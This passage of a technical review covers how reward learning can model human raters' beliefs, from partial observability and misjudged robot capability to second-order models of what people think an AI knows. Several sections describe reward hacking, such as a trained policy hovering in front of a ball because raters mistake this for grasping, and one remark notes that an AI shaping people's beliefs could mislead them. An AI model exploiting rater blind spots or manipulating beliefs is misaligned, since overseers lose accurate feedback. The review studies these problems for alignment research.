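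In the basic theory, the learner knows all four parts of the model and the rater's exact score for everything she sees. It then looks for feature rewards in V that reproduce her scores. Suppose it finds R′ when the true rewards are R. The difference, R′ − R, changes none of her scores. Mathematicians call the set of all differences with this property the kernel of E, or ker E. Applying Λ to such a difference shows how far the learner could be wrong about the true values. Lang and Forré therefore prove that the remaining ambiguity is exactly

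Λ(ker E ∩ V)

The AI's estimate of the true values can contain errors that fit the designer's assumptions and that the ratings could never reveal. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete when no such errors are possible. One way to guarantee this is to show raters enough variety that the actual features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of features the raters believed they saw.

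### The hand in front of the ball

Suppose grasping the ball is worth 10 to a rater and hovering in front of it is worth 0. The front camera records one clip of each, and she thinks both show a grasp, so she gives both a 10.

A standard reward model that has access to the hand's true position will learn to assign a reward of 10 to both grasping and hovering. If hovering is easier than grasping, a policy trained on this reward model will hover.

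A learner with the correct belief model knows that the rater thought she saw a grasp both times. Write the feature rewards as (grasping, hovering). The clips give the learner the same equation twice:

1 × grasping + 0 × hovering = 10

So grasping is worth 10, and the learner no longer takes the rating of the second clip as approval of hovering. But hovering could be worth 0, 50 or −100, since neither equation includes its value. Here ker E contains every pair (0, x), and the ambiguity consists of all possible errors in the value of hovering. More clips from the same camera would give the same equation again.

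A camera added at the side shows the gap between the hand and the ball, and the rater scores this view of the hovering hand at 0. This gives the learner a new equation, 0 × grasping + 1 × hovering = 0, so it can solve for both values. Her mistakes about clips from the front camera then cause no further error, because the learner correctly models what she thinks they show.

The side camera would not be enough for the standard reward model, because the same hovering hand would be rated 10 from the front and 0 from the side, and the model would average the ratings. With one clip of each, the least-squares value is 5. With nine front views for every side view, it is 9. The belief model instead explains why the ratings differ.

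The rater might also suspect that the front camera is misleading. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance of a grasp and a 10 percent chance of hovering, she rates both front views at 9. The learner can infer only that

0.9 × grasping + 0.1 × hovering = 9

The true rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy this, but 11 and −9 do too, so now even the value of grasping is uncertain. The side view again determines both rewards.

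Lang and Forré give an example with the same structure about evaluating computer code. An evaluator misses a security vulnerability in one program and doesn't notice a vulnerability in any other program. A reward function that gives positive reward to vulnerabilities then fits her feedback as well as the true one. If she also evaluates a program whose vulnerability she does notice, the learner can infer how good or bad she considers vulnerabilities, even though she still misses the first one. For each kind of problem, the learner needs feedback on at least one case where people notice it.

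Until then, the theory does not determine which of the remaining reward functions the learner should use, a question Lang and Forré leave to future work. Treating unknown values as zero would be right for the hovering hand but wrong for the vulnerability. A designer can at least use the calculation to find which features raters never recognise, then decide what else to show them.

### A belief model that is only good enough

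Nobody has an exact list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. If a model is complete and covers the rater's true model, any feature rewards that reproduce her ratings give the correct value for every trajectory.

Suppose the designer's model distinguishes two-finger grasps from three-finger grasps, while the rater thinks only of grasping. The designer's model covers hers because it can give both kinds of grasp a reward of 10. But if the clips contain only two-finger grasps, the value of a three-finger grasp is undetermined in the designer's model. Her own model doesn't have this gap because it treats all grasps alike. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

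The designer can reduce this ambiguity by adding assumptions to V, such as that both kinds of grasp are equally valuable. Lang and Forré give a similar example with a hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid. The evaluator can see whether the hand presses and which column the hand and button are in, but not which row. The designer knows that only pressing can earn a reward.

Without further assumptions, a reward function could add 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 for pressing in its mirror image. The evaluator always considers the two equally likely, so the changes cancel out in her ratings. If the designer assumes that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't affect the reward, those changes are impossible and the ambiguity disappears.

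A model can also be complete without covering the true one, which is dangerous. The standard reward model for the robot hand assumes that raters see what happened. When they have only the front camera, the model reproduces both ratings exactly and leaves no ambiguity, but its reward for hovering is off by 10 points. Completeness is a property of the designer's model, so it cannot show whether that model describes the rater correctly.

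### Using a foundation model to represent the rater

Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a foundation model, meaning a large pretrained network that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such a network converts its input into internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. The proposal uses them as features:

1. The network reads a full record of what the AI did. Its activations stand for the actual features.
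2. An adapted copy reads only what the rater saw. Its activations stand for the features she believed were present.
3. The learner fits one weight to each activation in the adapted copy, so that the weighted sum predicts her ratings.
4. It applies the same weights to the activations from the full record and trains the AI on the result.

In the robot hand example, the adapted copy would have to represent a hovering hand seen from the front as grasping, as the rater does. The network with the full record would represent the same hand as hovering, so the hand would no longer receive a reward learned for grasping.

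The method works without anyone identifying the rater's features, as long as they can be calculated as weighted sums of the network's activations. There is some evidence that they can, since researchers have found many human concepts represented this way in language models, and sparse autoencoders translate activations into features that people can interpret. But the theory requires an exact translation, even for features that people struggle to judge. For example, if a rater cares whether a mathematical proof is correct, the activations must encode whether it is.

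Making the adapted copy share the rater's mistakes is harder, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest asking the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They acknowledge that a network may imitate a person in its output without doing so in its activations. Other researchers have sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's activations even when the model's output was false. But a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments developed activations that also predict human brain activity in the same tasks.

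An earlier version of the network might miss the same things as the rater but represent "grasping" by a different pattern of activations. The weights learned in step 3 would then mean something else in step 4. Even if the patterns match, the adapted copy's activations must vary enough to determine the value of every pattern that can occur in the full records. This is the same completeness condition as before, but with thousands of activations instead of two features.

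The proposal also has to work with comparisons, since raters usually choose between clips instead of scoring them. Comparisons determine ratings only up to an added constant. This is harmless if the total strength of all features is the same in every clip and every trajectory, because adding 1 to each feature's reward then raises every value by the same amount. In foundation models, the total activation typically varies, so Lang and Forré's guarantee no longer holds. They say that only experiments can show how much this matters.

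Most of these difficulties don't arise when people make mistakes only because information is missing from what they see, and a more capable system would learn nothing more from the same view. The adapted copy can then be the original network, given exactly what the rater saw. Lang and Forré note that this is ordinary RLHF, except that while the reward model is trained on ratings, it is given what the rater saw instead of the full record. A developer could do this by storing the camera view or log with each rating, without any theory of how people form beliefs. It would not help when a vulnerability is visible in the code but the rater fails to understand it.

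Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and tests none of these versions. They propose starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs the researchers choose, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. Researchers could then vary how much the raters see and compare the method with standard RLHF, in which the reward model takes the full record as input.

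## When the human misjudges what the AI can do

Even a rater who sees and understands everything in a clip has to guess what would have happened next, because most clips end before the task does. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but scrapes the wall and receives a small penalty. The first clip contains no penalty, yet Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second. Their preference would depend on what they expect the car to do next, and so partly on how well they think it drives.

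### Three ways to score a clip

Three preference models put a score for each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula, but they calculate the scores differently.

| Model | Score of a clip | What the rater expects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σ r(s, a, s′) | Irrelevant, since only the clip counts |
| Regret-based | Σ [Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)] | The best possible behaviour |
| Belief-based | Σ [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)] | The behaviour of π, the policy she imagines |

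The sums run over the steps of the clip. V\*(s) is the reward still to come from state s if the robot acts optimally, and Q\*(s, a) is the same total if the robot takes action a first. The advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues call the clip's total shortfall its regret, so regret in this model is defined for a clip rather than a policy.

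Dandekar and colleagues proposed the belief-based model, in which V^π and Q^π are the corresponding totals for a robot that follows π. If every action has a certain outcome and later rewards count in full, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out:

belief-based score = Σ r + V^π(last state) − V^π(first state)

When two clips start in the same place, the rater compares the reward in each clip plus the reward she expects after it ends, V^π. The regret-based model uses V\* instead of V^π.

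Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The regret-based model gave people's choices a probability of about 57 percent (geometric mean), compared with 54 percent for summed reward and 50 percent for guessing. The gain is small, but other evidence also supports the regret-based model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (p < 0.0001).

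Bad moves in the game were easy to spot, but the best moves were hard to work out, so players probably did not know what optimal behaviour looked like from most positions. The study therefore supports the idea that expectations matter, but it does not show whose behaviour people imagine.

The regret-based model also has a theoretical advantage. If we add 2 to the reward for every step in the room with the rug, each step earns 1 instead of losing 1, and the robot does best by wandering around forever. But the change doesn't affect which of two equally long clips has the higher summed reward, so a learner that assumes people compare summed reward could not tell the two reward functions apart. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge clips by regret, an unlimited number of their preferences will always reveal which policies are optimal.

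### A safe choice and a risky one

Dandekar and colleagues use a small example to show how a rater's opinion of the robot can mislead training. A robot chooses between a safe route and a risky one. After the risky route it must make one more move, which either wins or loses. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and the safe route 0. The rater sees one clip of each route, and both clips stop after the first move, before the robot receives any reward.

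A rater who expects the robot to fail 10 percent of the time values the risky route at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she prefers it. If the trained robot actually fails 60 percent of the time, the risky route is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the robot would have done better on the safe one. If she instead expects 60 percent failure from a robot that fails 10 percent of the time, her preference for the safe route leads the robot to earn 0 instead of 0.8.

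With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that raters choose the risky clip 50 percent of the time, since neither clip contains any reward. The regret-based model predicts 73 percent, regardless of what they think of the robot. The belief-based model predicts 69 percent for the confident rater and 45 percent for the doubtful one.

Suppose a learner applies the regret-based model to many answers from raters who doubt the robot. The model assumes that these raters expect the robot to win after taking the risky route. They choose that route only 45 percent of the time, so the learner mistakes their low opinion of the robot for a dislike of winning and infers that a win is worth 0.2 less than the safe route.

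### What a rater should believe

A fixed set of clip pairs can be labelled in many ways, and training on each possible set of labels produces a policy. Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief as one that leads the rater to give the labels that produce the policy that earns the most reward.

If the labels are unlimited and free of error, and the robot can carry out any policy, the human should assume that the robot will behave optimally. But a robot with unreliable motors, a limited neural network or too few labels may never do so, and labels that assume it will can then do harm, as with the car on the cliff road.

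They also limit how much a mistaken belief can cost:

expected reward with her labels ≥ expected reward with ideal labels − δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the gap between the value she gives an action and its value under the ideal belief. If γ is 0.9, misjudging one action by 1 could lower the robot's return by up to 10. The bound divides by 1 − γ because a robot might face the misjudged choice at every step. The robot in the example faces it only once, so the confident rater's error of 1 lowers its return by only 0.2. A refined version of the bound weights each error by how often the trained robot reaches the state where the error occurs.

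The proof assumes one-step clips, noiseless labels and a policy that stores a separate action for each state. In a neural network, an error about one state could also change behaviour in others.

The proof also assumes that the values under the ideal belief equal the trained robot's actual reward, which the definition does not guarantee. In the example, any expected failure rate above 50 percent produces the right label, so 51 percent counts as ideal. A rater who expects 49 percent has a δ of 0.04, but her label loses 0.2 in reward if the robot fails 60 percent of the time, and 1 if it always fails. The bound is reliable only if δ measures the distance from an accurate belief.

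### Simulated raters and a clumsy robot

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of wrong beliefs in a 7-by-7 grid with one goal and two cliff squares. The robot took a random action some fraction of the time, and the simulated raters' belief about that fraction could be wrong. Each robot learned from preferences over 100 random trajectories. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random actions the rater assumes | Robot: 0% random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
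|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the robot with 10 percent random actions, which did better when raters assumed it made none. For the robot with 30 percent random actions, an accurate belief did better than an assumption of perfection, but the difference was small and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly.

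Less accurate beliefs also did not always lead to worse results. For the clumsiest robot, results were worse when the human assumed 10 percent of its actions were random than when the human assumed none were. The largest loss came from underestimating the perfect robot, whose return fell from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49. Exaggerating a robot's limits when warning raters could therefore do harm.

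### A video that changes people's answers

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's beliefs about an AI affect their preferences. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the two in each pair covered the same route for the same length of time. In each pair, one car drove faster but left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow car that the other stayed behind.

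After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call a small effect. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash prefers more cautious driving is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

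The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. This may have removed careless answers, but the videos could also have changed which answers people felt confident about. The crash video might also have made people think about the dangers of driving in general. To check this, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the replies for safety concerns. The ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash, which suggests that the video changed beliefs about this car. The study shows that beliefs can change preferences, but it did not train a car on the answers, so it doesn't measure how much better the resulting policy would be.

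### When people write the reward themselves

A person can make the same kind of mistake when she writes a reward function by hand. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from the states she wants the robot to reach or avoid. She chooses a reward function that would produce this behaviour in the robot as she imagines it. The reward function is misspecified if an optimal policy for the real robot violates her expectations about those states.

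In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed up the switches. She rewards the press she thinks leads to safety, so the robot ends up in the unsafe state. Any reward function that sends the real robot to safety would look wrong to her, so no single reward function works under both her beliefs and the facts.

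This depends on what she can reward. In the example, she can reward only actions, and the robot can take no action after pressing a switch. If she could reward the robot for arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work whichever switch led there. But rewarding outcomes does not solve every problem of this kind, because she may leave out states she wrongly thinks the robot cannot reach, such as standing on the table.

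Mechergui and Sreedharan's method uses her beliefs to infer what she might have wanted. It finds the policies that would be optimal for her reward function if her beliefs were true. States that all of these policies visit may be goals, and states that none of them visit may be forbidden. The real robot then looks for a policy that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it cannot find one, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict.

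The new method was tested on five types of gridworld, with up to 144 squares. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than five minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about the intended one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That version could not ask questions, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of modelling beliefs. The new method also received the user's beliefs as input, and the test program always answered its questions correctly. A real user might not know the answer, or might answer from the same mistaken beliefs.

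### Modelling the belief or correcting it

A learner that models beliefs does not necessarily need to know them in advance. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score each clip by

Σ r + V(last state)

where V is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come, right or wrong. The learner infers r and V together. This is the belief-based score from earlier, without the first state's value, which cancels when both clips start in the same place.

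In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. A rater wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. She prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A regret-based learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes she knows this too, infers a large reward on the left. Their learner can instead attribute her choice to V.

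The learner can separate r from V because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V adds the same amount to both, so any systematic preference between them must come from r. In the safe-or-risky example, the learner could infer from the two one-step clips only that the rater expects little from the risky position. To learn how much she values a win, it would need clips that continue until the robot wins.

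Marklund and Van Roy prove that r captures the rater's long-term goals if a reward function can represent those goals and she judges every clip by one consistent set of beliefs about how the future unfolds. Under those beliefs, how often each state occurs in the long run must not depend on the starting point. In simulations, their method recovered the reward function efficiently even when choices were based on false beliefs, but they did not test it on people.

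The other remedy is to change what raters believe. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about the robot's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. Any recordings should be a representative sample, since a selection that hides failures would manipulate the raters. The priming study gives this remedy some support, since a single video changed people's preferences. But recordings made early in training may show a much clumsier robot than training will eventually produce, and underestimating a capable robot was the worst mistake in the grid experiment.

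*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested a related kind of instruction, teaching people how to judge clips. Training people to use either summed reward or regret moved their answers towards the model they were taught (p < 0.01 for both, with ten people in each group). When people trained on one game and then judged clips from another, the training still worked for summed reward but had no significant effect for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out.

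Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards summed reward (p < 0.05), but asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

Bringing people's answers closer to a model did not always improve the reward functions learned from them. When people trained and answered on the same game, training them to use summed reward made the learned reward functions worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to that model's identifiability problems. The experiments also did not correct beliefs about a robot's abilities, so a person who has learned to judge decisions by regret can still be wrong about which decisions the robot can carry out.

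A proof and simulations therefore support modelling, while studies with people support correction but haven't shown that it produces a better robot. A developer could use both by showing raters representative behaviour and fitting V to whatever misjudgements remain. Only modelling can be applied to ratings people have already given, and it works only if enough of the old clips reach the same state with different rewards along the way.

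## When the human has beliefs about what the AI wants

A rater who judges a robot's abilities correctly can still be wrong about what it is trying to do or what it has learned from her. The robot has better evidence about these beliefs than about most of her other beliefs, because she forms them largely by watching it and it has a record of what it did in front of her.

Let z stand for the thing she is unsure of, which may be the reward function the robot pursues or the robot's current estimate of her own. She holds a distribution b, with a probability b(z) for each possibility. When she sees the robot take action a in state s, she updates b with Bayes' rule:

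new b(z) ∝ P(a | s, z) × b(z)

P(a | s, z) is her idea of how a robot with that z would act. She then gives feedback f with probability P(f | θ, b), where θ is her own reward function. The robot cannot observe b, so it uses the history h of what she has seen to estimate P(b | h), the probability that she holds each possible b. This estimate is the second-order model, and the robot can use it to interpret her feedback:

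P(θ | f, h) ∝ P(θ | h) × Σ P(f | θ, b) P(b | h)

The sum runs over every possible b, which an ordinary reward learner leaves out.

### Why a teacher goes quiet

Suppose an owner has taught her robot to go around the rug, and the robot is now 90 percent sure that the rug matters to her. She starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the robot has learned this. She thinks a robot that has learned it would take the detour nine times in ten, and one that has not would take it half the time. After she sees three detours, she puts the chance at 85 percent and stops watching.

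The robot then crosses the rug three times to save steps, and she says nothing. If she did not care about the rug, she would certainly say nothing. If she cared and was watching, she would object to eight crossings in ten. If the robot assumes she is still watching, it lowers its probability that she cares about the rug from 90 percent to 7 percent. If it works out that she has stopped watching, and would now notice and object to only one crossing in ten, the probability stays at 87 percent. Her silence is weak evidence of indifference because the robot's earlier good behaviour led her to stop watching.

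The meaning of a repeated lesson also depends on what the teacher thinks the robot knows. When the family member in Mirenzi and Admoni's example teaches the mug's place again, she may be doing so only because she thinks the robot has not learned it yet. A learner that ignores this could infer that the mug is unusually important.

### Examples chosen for the person watching

A robot can also use a second-order model to decide what to show people. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues wanted people to be able to predict how a self-driving car would behave in situations they had never seen. The car already has its reward function, which weighs features such as efficiency and distance from other cars, and it chooses which traffic situations to demonstrate. If it changes lanes on an empty road, a passenger cannot tell whether it is cautious or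 aggressive. With another car alongside, an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while a cautious one brakes and merges behind.

The car shows the passenger at most ten examples, each time choosing the situation that most increases the probability its model of the passenger assigns to the true weights. A passenger who reasoned exactly would rule out all weights for which the car's trajectory was not optimal. A car designed on this assumption may stop after one or a few examples, although real passengers often cannot tell an optimal trajectory from a slightly worse one.

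Huang and colleagues therefore tried models of less exact reasoning. In some, the passenger rules out a set of weights only if the best trajectory under those weights differs from the observed one by more than a threshold. In others, the passenger assigns the weights a probability that falls exponentially as the difference grows. They measured the difference by reward, by physical distance, or by whether the two trajectories followed the same broad strategy. The exponential model based on reward is the Boltzmann model again, but here the passenger uses it to interpret the car.

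In a user study, only one of these models of people's inferences led to significantly better teaching than the exact model. The others did about as well as the exact one. The best results came from an algorithm that also made sure people saw every strategy the car could use.

### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

Huang and colleagues' car has nothing to learn from its passenger, but a robot that is still learning has to ask questions, and people draw conclusions from what it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn most about height, it might ask about two motions, one that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and doesn't. The owner may then think the robot is also unsure about stacking.

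They summarise what the robot has learned as z = (μ, σ). For each feature, μ is the average value in the behaviour the robot would choose now, and σ is how much that value varies across the reward functions it still considers possible. They assume that the owner considers only the last few questions and expects each question to resemble z:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and spread of the features in the motions shown. Suppose the robot is sure about stacking but unsure about height, with an average height of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. If it shows two motions that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches z exactly. The misleading question above would instead match a robot that was unsure about both features. If we ignore the normalising factor, three such questions shift the owner's odds about 5 to 1 towards that wrong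 conclusion, and three matching questions shift them equally far towards the right one.

A question can reveal a lot to the person but teach the robot nothing. For example, two motions might vary in height along the way but have the same average height. The robot therefore chooses the question that maximises

information gained about θ + λ × b(z\*)

Here z\* is what the robot has learned, and b(z\*) is the probability the robot predicts its owner would assign to z\* after the question. The designer sets λ. Once the robot has little left to learn, the second term dominates, and it asks questions mainly to show the owner what it has learned.

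In an online survey, 50 people correctly inferred which preferences a robot was unsure about from questions chosen to reveal this (p < 0.001). Habibian and colleagues then asked ten people to teach a robot arm in person, once with questions chosen only to inform the robot and once with questions chosen also to reveal its uncertainty. Participants found the second kind of question easier to answer and more revealing (p < 0.01 for both), but their ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly.

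Another ten people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, people never became confident enough to stop and answered all twelve, but with the combined questions they stopped after about six. In a separate task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this only with the combined questions.

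In these small studies, people were better able to tell when to stop and what was still missing. The robot interpreted their answers in the ordinary way, so the benefit came entirely from changing what people believed.

### Teaching as a two-way inference

In Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, the robot's interpretation changes too. A human and a robot cook together in a simulated kitchen, and only the human knows the recipe. She chooses her actions with probability

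P(action | θ, b_R) ∝ exp(β × Q)

where b_R is the robot's belief about the recipe, and Q is the reward the team can expect if she takes that action. Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action. The robot interprets it by putting the same formula into Bayes' rule, so its interpretation also depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve the two equations together, working backwards from the end of the task, to find a pair of rules that fit each other.

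In one scenario, the human wants soup but the robot expects salad. On her second turn she waits. If she had wanted salad and known the robot was unsure, she would have added spinach, so the robot infers that she wants soup. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe learns too little from her waiting and fails. Her inaction is strong evidence, unlike the owner's silence about the rug, because the two people have different beliefs about what the robot knows.

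With four recipes and β = 5, the human and robot cooked the right dish 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent under standard inverse reinforcement learning. At β = 1, the figures were 29 and 24 percent, because the robot can learn little from a very noisy person's actions, however it interprets them. The simulated human always acted according to the robot's model of her, which assumes she can work out b_R, apart from random errors.

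*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) criticises this assumption. Its simulated human has to estimate b_R from the robot's actions. She keeps 100 particles, each a belief the robot might hold. After every turn she updates each particle as the robot would update its belief, gives more weight to those that predicted the robot's action, and resamples them in proportion to their weights.

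This makes the model of the human more realistic. But when the robot plans or updates its own belief, the method substitutes b_R for her estimate of b_R, on the grounds that the two will eventually match. Until they do, the robot interprets her actions as if her estimate were correct, so it would still misread an owner who wrongly thought it had learned a lesson.

In two simulated environments, Li and colleagues' method gave the robot a more accurate idea of the human's preferences than three earlier methods did. The simulations also show that the human can correctly estimate the robot's belief while the robot remains unsure what she wants. With β = 10, her estimate came to match the robot's belief after about 80 steps, compared with 140 for β = 5, but the robot ended up less sure of her true preferences than it did with β = 5. Suppose she wants soup, and every step so far would suit salad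 equally well. The robot gives each recipe a 50 percent chance and she knows it, so her estimate is correct, but the robot still does not know which to cook.

### Partners who guess the AI's goal

People also form beliefs about which goal an AI is pursuing, and adjust their plans accordingly. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba et al., 2024) describes a human and an AI who need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. The human is closer to the hydrant. An AI that expects her to take the nearest tool makes the long trip to the extinguisher. If she watches where the AI goes and adapts, the AI can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to her, which is faster.

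Yu and colleagues modelled people's beliefs about an AI's goal in two stages. They first trained a neural network on the moves of 190 people in a grid game. It predicted 79 percent of new moves, compared with 45 percent for a model that assumes people always take the shortest path. They then assumed that people expect an AI to move like the people in this data, and that people infer the AI's goal with Bayes' rule.

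In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners. Each player could reach two of four goals, and the pair scored only if both reached the same type. The AI trained with the belief model scored highest, ahead of one that modelled only people's behaviour (p < 0.0001). An AI that chooses its moves for their effect on a person's beliefs could mislead that person, but in this experiment the person and the AI shared a score.

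### A learner that notices what its teacher has missed

These robots all show people something or plan around people's beliefs, but none looks for the cause of a person's mistake. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that does. A person teaches it a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values for each. A rule might put red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and allow green cards in either. After the teacher places a card, the learner states something it believes, and she ends the session when she thinks it knows the rule.

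There are 24 possible rules. An ordinary learner keeps a probability for each one, while Callaghan and colleagues' learner keeps a joint probability for each combination of a rule and a model of the teacher. Every teacher model contains its own version of what she thinks the learner believes. After each card, the learner does three things:

1. It works out how each modelled teacher would now revise her view of the learner's belief.
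2. It predicts which card each of them would place next.
3. When the real teacher places a card, it gives more probability to the models that predicted it.

The teacher models differ in how strongly they show two biases. One is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging probability by similarity. A teacher with this bias keeps placing typical red and blue cards and overlooks the cards needed to rule out other explanations. If all her red cards have diamonds on them, the learner cannot tell whether she is sorting by colour or by shape, but the answer seems obvious to her. The other is confirmation bias, which leads her to expect the learner's replies to be about the rule she has in mind, so she may read a remark about red cards as a sign that the learner has understood.

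By default, the learner reports how sure it is about one part of the rule, for example "I think the Class is Shape". If it estimates that the teacher is wrong about what the learner knows, it also says what she seems to be teaching and names an alternative it has not ruled out.

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, excluding three who had misunderstood the task and two for whom the software failed. Each participant taught three learners, in varying order. One learner used the full second-order model. Another gave two ordinary confidence reports whenever the second-order model would have detected a mistaken belief, and the third gave two reports at random times. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the reports' content from that of their timing. Participants earned a bonus for ending the session as soon as the learner had learned the rule.

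| Outcome | Result for the second-order learner |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of the next card after two statements | Better than both other learners (p < 0.003 for each) |
| Informativeness of the next card after one statement | Better than the learner with random timing (p < 0.0006) |
| Rated usefulness of feedback | 3.62, against 3.14 for both other learners (p < 0.005 for each) |
| Teaching actions before a successful end | Fewer, but only marginally significant overall (p < 0.082) |
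| Premature attempts to end | Fewer, but only marginally significant overall (p < 0.100) |
| Cards placed after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference |
| Thinking time and session length | No significant difference |
| Teachers' confidence, relevance of feedback, pleasantness | No significant difference |

Informativeness here means how much a card taught the learner, as a share of what the best available card would have taught it. Timing helped by itself, since the learner with well-timed ordinary reports also got more informative cards than the one with random timing (p < 0.025).

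People chose better cards, though many said the learners seemed the same to them. There is much weaker evidence that their beliefs about the learner became more accurate. The most direct measure, the number of unnecessary cards they placed after the learner knew the rule, did not improve, even though each one reduced their bonus. Callaghan and colleagues suggest the task was too simple to show larger effects.

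Part of the benefit may also have come from the extra statement simply being more helpful. It named an alternative that the teacher had not yet ruled out, such as fill instead of shape, which told her almost directly which card to place. A learner could name the most likely alternative without modelling her beliefs.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

An obvious practical objection is that nested beliefs require too much computation. Suppose there are only three possible rules and every probability is a multiple of 0.1. The learner could then hold 66 different beliefs. The teacher's view of the learner is a distribution over those 66 beliefs. If its probabilities are also multiples of 0.1, there are about 830 billion possible views, and the second-order model is a distribution over all of them.

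Practical methods track only a small part of this. Callaghan and colleagues consider a limited set of teacher models, and Habibian and colleagues reduce the robot's belief to two numbers per feature. Callaghan and colleagues also avoid the step that takes the most computation, planning far ahead over all possible beliefs. Their learner instead updates the nested beliefs and picks its next statement. Fisac and colleagues do plan ahead, but concede that their method remains intractable in general. The computational objection is therefore strongest against the version of the requirement that includes planning. Interpretation and correction need an estimate of what the person believes now, but not a long-term plan for changing it. Even so, Callaghan and colleagues say they must reduce the computation before their approach can handle more complex tasks.

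Beliefs about beliefs can also continue without end. The owner has beliefs about the robot, the robot has beliefs about those, and she may have beliefs about what the robot thinks she believes. Fisac and colleagues end the regress by looking for a pair of rules, one for each side, such that neither side gains from another round of reasoning. But more than one pair may fit. If the owner has a blue button and a red button, she and the robot could agree that blue means "pick up the blue object" or that it means "pick up the red one". Either convention works, but only if both use it. People tend to settle on the obvious choice, but which choice is obvious can't be worked out from the equations.

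The alternative is to stop at a fixed depth. Yu and colleagues stop when the person assumes that the AI ignores her. They cite earlier research in which people playing cooperative games reasoned only one or two steps deep. If this holds more widely, an AI that modelled many more steps would be modelling thoughts that most people do not have. Modelling more steps plausibly brings diminishing returns, but none of these experiments compared a second-order learner with a deeper one.

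### When the second-order model is wrong

A robot that models people's beliefs can model them badly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) tests one version of this problem. It distinguishes a literal human, who pursues her goal without trying to teach, from a teaching human, who chooses actions that will inform a robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a teaching-aware robot assumes she is teaching.

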